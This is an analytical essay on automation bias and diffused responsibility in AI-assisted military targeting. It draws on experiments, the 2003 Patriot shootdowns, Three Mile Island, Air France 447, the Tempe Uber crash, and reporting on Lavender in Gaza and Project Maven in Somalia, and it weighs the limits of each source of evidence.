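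A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better routine performance (+0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It was also correlated with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Its effect on how heavy the workload felt was weak and inconsistent.

The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. People who still had to choose an action apparently understood the situation better. In a targeting cell, the equivalent change would be from software that labels buildings to software that recommends which one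 to strike.

The −0.90 figure deserves caution because not all six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions without measuring how large the differences were, and nearly all the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning think the meta-analysis's selection criteria were reasonable, but their doubts about complex systems apply to these experiments too.

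More recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so another change over the same months, such as in the mix of patients, might explain the drop. If the software was the cause, these experienced doctors lost skill within months.

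A similar loss among analysts would be harder to notice. A hospital can count the growths its doctors find, but an armed force may never learn how many wrong targets its analysts would once have rejected.

### Too little time, too many targets

Even an alert and skilled reviewer needs time to catch errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, one American unit using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required over 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. These figures don't show how many errors the 20 people would catch.

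A simple formula relates the number of targets to the number of mistakes that get through:

errors approved = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of nominations, e is the share of them that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. The table compares two invented systems. The second is twice as accurate and produces ten times as many nominations.

| | Slower system | Faster system |
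|---|---|---|
| Nominations (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong (e) | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong nominations (N × e) | 10 | 50 |
| Share of those caught (d) | 70% | 20% |
| Errors approved | 3 | 40 |
| Errors approved per 100 nominations | 3 | 4 |

The more accurate system causes more wrongful approvals, and at a higher rate, because people check its nominations less thoroughly. An increase from 100 nominations to 1,000 could by itself raise the number of errors from 3 to 30, and the military might gain more from the extra nominations, but the larger volume wouldn't explain the higher error rate.

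The fall in d is assumed but plausible. If both cells have 50 hours of reviewers' time, the first can spend 30 minutes on each nomination and the second only 3. The second cell's reviewers also see wrong nominations half as often, which may make them less watchful.

Reviewers of the faster system would have to catch 40 percent of its mistakes to match the slower system's rate of 3 errors per 100 nominations, and 94 percent to keep the total at 3 errors. A buyer who knows only that the faster system is twice as accurate can't tell whether reviewers are likely to achieve either.

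The formula leaves out valid targets that reviewers wrongly reject, and it treats all mistakes as equal, whether the strike hits an empty shed or a full school. It is also hard to use because d doesn't appear in any log. A cell can count the errors it caught, but not the ones it missed, unless someone investigates the strikes or tests the reviewers with nominations known to be wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

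The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies each by comparing its speed, path and other features with stored criteria. The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew appeared to be under attack. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without the aircrew realising.

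The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British inquiry found several contributing causes. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just the threat in Iraq. The crew had completed their training, but it focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the software to reclassify it.

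On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that a commander ordered the launchers to be ready but didn't order them to fire. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

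A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot's performance reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

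The task force also noted that Patriot units had faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate can make a worrying share of the alarms false. Suppose every flight came within range of a battery, and the software mistook one in 10,000 for a missile. There would be about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software classified 99.99 percent of aircraft correctly would trust each alarm far too much.

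The Tornado crew died after a Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, which resembles the errors of commission Skitka found. But her students had accurate gauges, while the Patriot crew had little evidence against the software. Their one independent check, the electronic challenge, also failed. More vigilance might have made them hesitate, but it would not have given them the missing information. I think the case is better evidence of problems with time, training and system design than of inattentive operators.

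### Students, soldiers and doctors

Few experiments have tested automation bias in military decisions. In the largest, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify military targets. Participants made a first judgment, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore lead some users to rely on AI too much, by giving them confidence in it before they understand how it fails.

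Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had better-calibrated trust in the algorithm and were less prone to error. Their military education may have helped, but the researchers say they cannot prove this. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and put no lives at stake. The result is encouraging about future officers, but it is weak evidence of how a tired analyst would perform after months of using the same software.

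Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall which symbol went with an image. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to launch a missile. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their judgment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

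Holbrook's task made people unsure of their own memory and gave them nothing else to check, so deferring to an adviser was fairly reasonable if the adviser seemed competent. The experiment is therefore a good model of a reviewer who sees a target only briefly, but not of a targeting cell that can request another photograph.

Advice from a language model such as ChatGPT may be harder to doubt because it comes with fluent reasons. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for doctors whose recommendations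 didn't contain the errors. Training evidently didn't protect them fully, though the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

Asking a model to explain its answers may not solve the problem. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that detailed explanations can overload people and lead them to accept the answer. Fluent, confident output can also seem correct when it isn't. The paper reviews other people's research in several professions and doesn't test the idea in a targeting cell, where an analyst might have to read hundreds of such explanations in a shift.

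Trained professionals are vulnerable too, but experience may help with some errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent for the inexperienced radiologists and about 45 percent for the very experienced ones. But in Mosier's simulator, the more experienced airline pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

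Experiments on volunteers can identify how supervision fails, but a force would have to test its own reviewers on its own system to learn how often they fail. Military crews have procedures, colleagues and a sense of the stakes that volunteers lack, which could help them catch errors. They also work long shifts, have superiors waiting for an answer and may have seen the software get things right for months, which could make them miss more.

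### When automation does better

People also make mistakes without automation, and a good aid can prevent more errors than it causes. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid led students into new errors on a few events but helped them on many more. The 2014 meta-analysis also found that automation improved routine performance.

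Automation has the clearest advantage in narrow, predictable tasks. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* says full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. The Defense Science Board task force judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, but it was dangerous to aircraft because telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft is a less predictable problem.

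*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated weapon release. Under partial automation, the system located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of the weapon. Both partial and full automation improved tracking compared with manual control, but pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation. This supports leaving the final release to a person, at least where that person has time to decide, but it doesn't show that the person would notice if the computer had identified the wrong target.

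People can also make deadly mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the result. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. Aegis didn't conclusively identify the aircraft, but its data should have made the crew doubt that they were under attack.

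A fair comparison therefore has to include the errors people would make unaided and how much harm each kind of error does. In Skitka's total, a missed gauge reading and a wrong button press each count as one error. In targeting, bombing a school is a very different mistake from failing to find a barracks, so software could raise the number of correct decisions and still lead to more civilian deaths.

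## How responsibility spreads along a targeting chain, and who gets the blame

Armed forces usually have several people check a machine's proposed target for errors, and each of them may be able to stop it. If a wrong target gets through, they have all contributed, and each can blame someone else. Yet the public, and sometimes a court, may blame just one of them, often whoever was nearest to the machine when it failed.

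### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

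In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, describe the other three: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. All of these could arise after a bad strike. For example, a vendor might call a wrong label a bug, while an officer says the system nominated the target.

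Software also influences the choices people make. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that the ability to choose and act is then distributed between people and machines and comes from their interaction. Decision-support software lets staff search far more data than they could read, but its output leaves out context they would need to understand how people behave. They may therefore reach a different decision than they would have alone, even though nothing has overruled them. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from more room for human judgment to more machine influence.

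Distributed agency seems more useful for describing how people reached a decision than for dividing the blame. Bode herself points out that people design these systems and build their own values into them, and that legal institutions need humans to hold to account.

The phrase "many hands" can refer to three problems. Several people may share responsibility for a strike, each may feel less responsible than they would alone, and outsiders may be unable to find out who did what. Each problem can occur without the others. Two officers who plan a raid together and keep full records share responsibility, but they may feel it strongly and be easy to identify. A person working alone may feel little responsibility because a machine recommended the target.

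Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily make anyone less responsible. If two guards sleep through the same watch, each has neglected their duty as badly as a lone guard would have.

Investigators may also choose not to tell outsiders who did what. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. It interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents and published a 567-page report, but deliberately didn't pass judgment on individuals. One of its chairmen later said naming culprits would have torn the commission apart and destroyed its credibility. Thompson understands the political pressure but thinks an account that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

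An AI-assisted strike may also be technically hard to investigate. When one AI system's output becomes another's input, errors can grow and become hard to trace, according to Ahmed and colleagues. An armed force that doesn't want to name anyone could then claim, more or less plausibly, that nobody can tell who was at fault.

### One wrong target, seven people

The table below adds detail to the invented school strike and introduces a developer, who builds the ranking software, and an integrator, who connects the software to the command's data and screens. None of the details comes from the investigation of the real strike in Minab.

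| Person | What they see | What they assume | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database keeper | An 11-year-old entry saying "barracks", one of thousands overdue for review | Anyone planning a strike will check the site again | Mark old entries as unverified; compare them with new photographs |
| Model developer | A program whose answers match the database in 96 percent of tests | The database is correct | Test the program on sites that someone has checked independently |
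| Integrator | A crowded screen and a deadline | Analysts can look up an entry's age if they need it | Keep the "last checked" date on the screen |
| Analyst | The word "barracks", a high ranking and a three-minute limit; a recent photograph is two clicks away | The agency keeps its entries current | Open the photograph; reject the target |
| Lawyer | A file that describes a military building and expects no civilian deaths | The analyst has confirmed what the building is | Ask when anyone last looked at it |
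| Commander | A one-page summary with two approvals | Two people have checked the target separately | Require a recent source for every target; allow more time |
| Launch crew | Coordinates, a time and a valid order | Everyone else has done their job | Very little, unless something looks wrong |

The database keeper relies on people later in the targeting chain to check the entry, while they rely on the database keeper to have checked it already. Each person can sincerely believe that somebody has checked the building when nobody has.

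The developer's tests can't expose the mistake because they score the program against the database, so a program that correctly identified the school would have scored lower. The integrator's layout choice removed the date that might have made the analyst, the lawyer or the commander suspicious, though the choice looks minor and few people would call it a targeting decision.

Under Thompson's usual test, a person's act or omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Most people in the table plausibly meet this test, since any of several checks could have exposed the error. But they aren't all equally to blame. Thompson distinguishes between being one of many causes and being a cause worth singling out, and the difference depends partly on what we expect of someone in that position. The analyst's job was to confirm the target, so the analyst's failure to open the photograph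 matters more than the same failure by the integrator would have.

Thompson rejects the launch crew's possible excuse that another crew would have fired if they had refused. If that excuse works for one crew, it also works for the next, and eventually nobody is responsible. The crew's better excuse is that they didn't know about the school and had no reason to suspect it.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the commander. According to Thompson, an official can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The commander couldn't have guessed that this building had become a school, but should have known that some entries in a large, old database would be wrong. The integrator might plead that the deadline left no choice. Thompson says that officials who make this excuse usually mean they didn't choose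 their options, so we should ask which options they had. The integrator could at least have told the command that the date was missing.

Thompson accepts that this method has a limit, because even when we find every fault, the faults can look tiny beside the harm. In the example, an overdue review, a missing date and an unopened photograph led to the deaths of many children at a school. He therefore also looks at who designed the process, or had the knowledge and authority to fix it and didn't. In this case, someone allowed a lawyer, an analyst and a commander to depend on the same database entry.

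### Three checks on the same record

The commander thinks that several checks make a mistake very unlikely. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30 percent of wrong targets. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

Out of 1,000 wrong targets, the first reviewer lets through 300, the second lets through 90 of those, and the third lets through 27.

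The multiplication is valid only if each reviewer is as likely to catch the wrong targets that earlier reviewers missed as any other wrong target. This isn't true when reviewers check against the same faulty record. In the worst case they all miss the same 300 targets, so the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one missed.

A mixture is more realistic. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors come from a record that all three reviewers trust, so all three miss them. Each reviewer also misses 100 of the other 800 by chance, which again makes 300 misses per reviewer.

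| Wrong targets that get through, out of 1,000 | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| 200 errors from a shared record, the rest independent | 300 | about 213 | about 202 |
| Identical mistakes | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In the middle row, a fourth reviewer would catch at most two more errors, while correcting the record could prevent up to 200. Knowing only that each reviewer misses 30 percent of errors isn't enough to tell which row describes the command.

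More than 30 percent of errors can get through when reviewers check less carefully because they expect others to catch their mistakes. If three reviewers all miss the same half of 1,000 errors, 500 get through. If their mistakes are independent, the three together will miss fewer errors than one reviewer who misses 30 percent, as long as each misses less than about two-thirds. A command would probably gain more from giving one reviewer a separate source than from telling all three to try harder.

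Checks by people in different jobs aren't independent if they rely on the same information. A lawyer may catch a legal error that an analyst would miss, but a lawyer working from the analyst's file has no better way of knowing what the building is.

### A second person in the cockpit

Adding a second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), even though aircrews are supposed to check each other. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties.

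Either result was plausible beforehand, because two people might notice more than one, but each might also make less effort in company, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Students working alone or in pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the automated aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six bad instructions.

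Those numbers suggest that the students in each pair weren't checking independently. If one student follows about 54 percent of bad instructions, two students checking independently would both follow a bad instruction about 29 percent of the time, or fewer than two times out of six. With 48 pairs, a drop that large should have been easy to detect.

The multiplication problems may have prevented the co-pilots from helping much, so the experiment doesn't show that a second person is useless. A related NASA study found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. A second analyst in a targeting cell who has other work and looks at the same screen may also add little.

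### Feeling less responsible

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) examines how orders affect people's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim, and the commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. The researchers measured sense of agency indirectly, through how much time people perceived between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive less time when they feel they caused the effect.

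The agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they used someone else to deliver the shock. Some of the feeling seems to have disappeared rather than passed from agent to commander, so neither had a full sense of having caused the pain.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) extended this work to people who relay an order. They had about the same sense of agency as commanders. Brain measurements also indicated that people's empathy for the victim was different when they gave or relayed an order than when they delivered the shock themselves. Many people in a targeting chain are intermediaries, including commanders who apply priorities set by a higher headquarters.

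These experiments involved direct orders from one person to another, with no AI. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* also points out that the civilian volunteers in the earlier work may be used to more autonomy than military personnel. Ahmed and colleagues discuss a related worry about AI, "moral outsourcing", in which people under stress may leave ethical and legal responsibility to a system because it seems objective. This is plausible, but the shock experiments don't test it.

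A weaker feeling of agency doesn't make anyone less responsible, because the agent still pressed the button and the commander still gave the order. But people who feel less responsible may be less inclined to question a target.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, responsibility that many people share can fall on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

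One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Workers had accidentally left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of an important water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

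News reports blamed human error. The presidential commission recognised deeper problems, including the "mindset" at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention to those mistakes obscured the people who designed the control room, cut corners on valve tests and ignored a clogged filter that had caused trouble before.

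Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled; recovering required lowering it. The wings eventually reached such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through their control sticks.

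French investigators described a combination of equipment, training and crew responses, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

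Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in six known accidents. The public blamed the computer, and patients and families sued the manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians weren't blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the fault, and the technicians could have learned of it only from patients who felt pain. She expects operators to take more of the blame when an accident makes news at once. They also seem more likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to intervene.

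A strike on a school meets both conditions. Pictures of the damage can appear within hours, while the records that explain it may stay secret for years. Someone also approved the target and could have refused. Bode expects that people "in the loop" will still look like the main decision-makers even where they have little real influence.

Elish mainly studied American news coverage and public perceptions, not military inquiries. Armed forces may have reasons to protect their own people, and their investigators sometimes look beyond the operator, as the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown did. The moral crumple zone is a reasonable warning about AI-assisted strikes, but her cases can't show how often it will occur.

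### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Its software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's own safety features didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Elish reports that the car would probably have stopped before hitting her if those features had been working.

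A video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The board concluded that the probable cause was that the driver, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had put two employees in each test car but removed the second a few months before the crash.

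Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The driver doesn't fit the idea of a blameless operator well. Her job was to watch the road, she had a brake pedal, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. But Uber had given her a monotonous watching task, which people are known to do badly, and had taken away a colleague and a backup braking system. It seems fair to blame the driver for looking away, but she was the only party to face a criminal penalty, which seems unfair.

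The term "moral crumple zone" can blur two complaints. Sometimes people blame an operator who couldn't have prevented the harm. In other cases the operator could have prevented it, but so could several other people who escape blame. An inquiry can correct the second injustice by holding those people responsible too, without clearing the operator.

### Blame when both person and machine err

Experiments on how people assign blame for car crashes support part of Elish's argument. Iyad Rahwan and other researchers asked people to assess hypothetical crashes involving human and automated drivers. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes in a car under shared control, people blamed the machine less. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Rahwan concluded that the public,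 and perhaps courts, would tend to absolve the technology and therefore the carmaker.

A human mistake seems to draw attention away from the machine's. People did blame a machine that erred alone, so this isn't simply because they think machines can't be blamed.

If people judge strikes in the same way, a requirement for human approval could protect software makers from blame. When an AI system proposes a wrong target, the strike normally goes ahead only if the person approving it misses the error. Almost every wrongful strike of this kind will appear to involve two mistakes, and people may give the machine's mistake less weight. The comparison is uncertain because the participants judged cars rather than weapons, and military investigators should have more evidence than a short description of a crash. Rahwan suggested that regulators may need to set safety standards for shared-control cars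 because the public and juries might be too lenient towards the technology.

### A fair chance to prevent the harm

To decide whether blame is fair, an investigator can ask what evidence the operator had, how long they had to understand it and what power they had to act on it. The table applies these questions to cases from this section and the Patriot shootdown.

| Person | Evidence of the problem | Time | Power to act | Fair chance? |
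|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Misleading instruments | Hours, but with many alarms at first | Could leave the pumps running | Poor at first |
| Air France pilots | Stall warnings, but confusing ones | About four minutes | Could lower the nose | Partial |
| Therac-25 technicians | None except patients' pain | Little during a treatment | Could stop treatments, but had no reason to | No |
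| Patriot crew that hit the Tornado | Little evidence against the software | About a minute | Could hold fire, at some risk to themselves | Poor |
| Tempe safety driver | A pedestrian on the road ahead | Seconds | Could brake | Yes, but in a badly designed job |
| Analyst in the school example | A photograph two clicks away | Three minutes | Could reject the target | Yes for this target |
| Launch crew in the school example | None | Varies | Could refuse the order, but had no reason to | No |

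The answers are judgments, and some are open to dispute. Elish herself writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, although poor training and confusing alarms made that much harder. A rule that always held the operator responsible, or always the system, would get some of these cases wrong.

At three minutes per target, an analyst reviews 160 targets in an eight-hour shift. If opening a recent photograph and studying it properly takes five minutes, the analyst could overrun the limit for one target and make up the time elsewhere, but studying photographs for all 160 would take more than 13 hours. An investigator who already knows which target was the school will ask why the analyst didn't open that photograph, but during the shift the analyst had no way of knowing which targets needed the extra time.

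The analyst may still be at fault, for instance by accepting targets without protest when there was no time to check them. But the commander who set the three-minute limit could have calculated before the shift began that nobody would be able to examine every photograph.

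## AI-supported target selection in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Israel and the United States have used AI to help select targets in recent wars. Neither government usually says which strikes the software influenced, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials, journalists and groups that record deaths.

### Lavender in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark residents as suspected militants, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His article *'Lavender'* (2024) appeared in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run. The officers said the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored other residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

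At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. That figure depended on how high a score the officers required and whom they counted as a militant. One source complained that the training data included civil defence workers. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. Another, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home.

Staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged about 90 percent of them correct. Abraham reported that the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. If the same error rate held across the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army didn't attack everybody on the list, so this figure isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate may have changed over time, because lowering the threshold adds people who resemble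 known militants less closely.

People still approved the attacks. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, a single officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss most of the errors the officers described. The system sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

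Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The officers said the limit in the early weeks was 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant. With a limit that high, even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to many civilian deaths.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

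This denial is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in early 2023 by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described machine-learning software that started from known Hamas members and found other people who resembled them, and said the military had used it in 2021. He added that people made the final decisions. If he was describing Lavender or a forerunner, the talk supports the officers' account of what the software did, but not their account of how little people checked its output.

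Later reporting has confirmed more about Israel's rules than about its software. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it followed the law. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures, and the dead no doubt included fighters whom Israel hadn't identified. Neither report separates strikes that used Lavender from those that didn't.

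The claims of a 10 percent error rate and 20-second approvals depend on the officers' word. The *Guardian* also published their accounts in April 2024, but this isn't independent confirmation because it relied on the same six people. The officers had direct experience, so their accounts are decent evidence of how some units worked, but weaker evidence of how the whole army did.

### Project Maven in Somalia

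Researchers have counted strikes and deaths in Somalia but know much less about how the US military used Project Maven's software there. The early programs detected objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), cites the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that they arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. People still decided whether to attack what the software detected.

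Airwars records alleged US strikes in Somalia and the minimum number of civilians killed in them. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results, and the table adds a calculation of deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
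| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the remaining 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike.

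The change in the last row may be due to chance. The proportions imply that about 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 of the later ones caused reported civilian casualties. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

More importantly, other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. These changes could explain the rise in strikes, the rise in deaths per strike, or both.

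A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show that AI caused the change in harm. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules, or examine a region where the United States loosened its rules in the same way but didn't introduce the software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts this limitation in The Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), and acknowledges that other factors contributed to the increase.

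Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is fair, but the Somalia figures couldn't have shown a modest benefit. The totals might look the same if Maven had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more.

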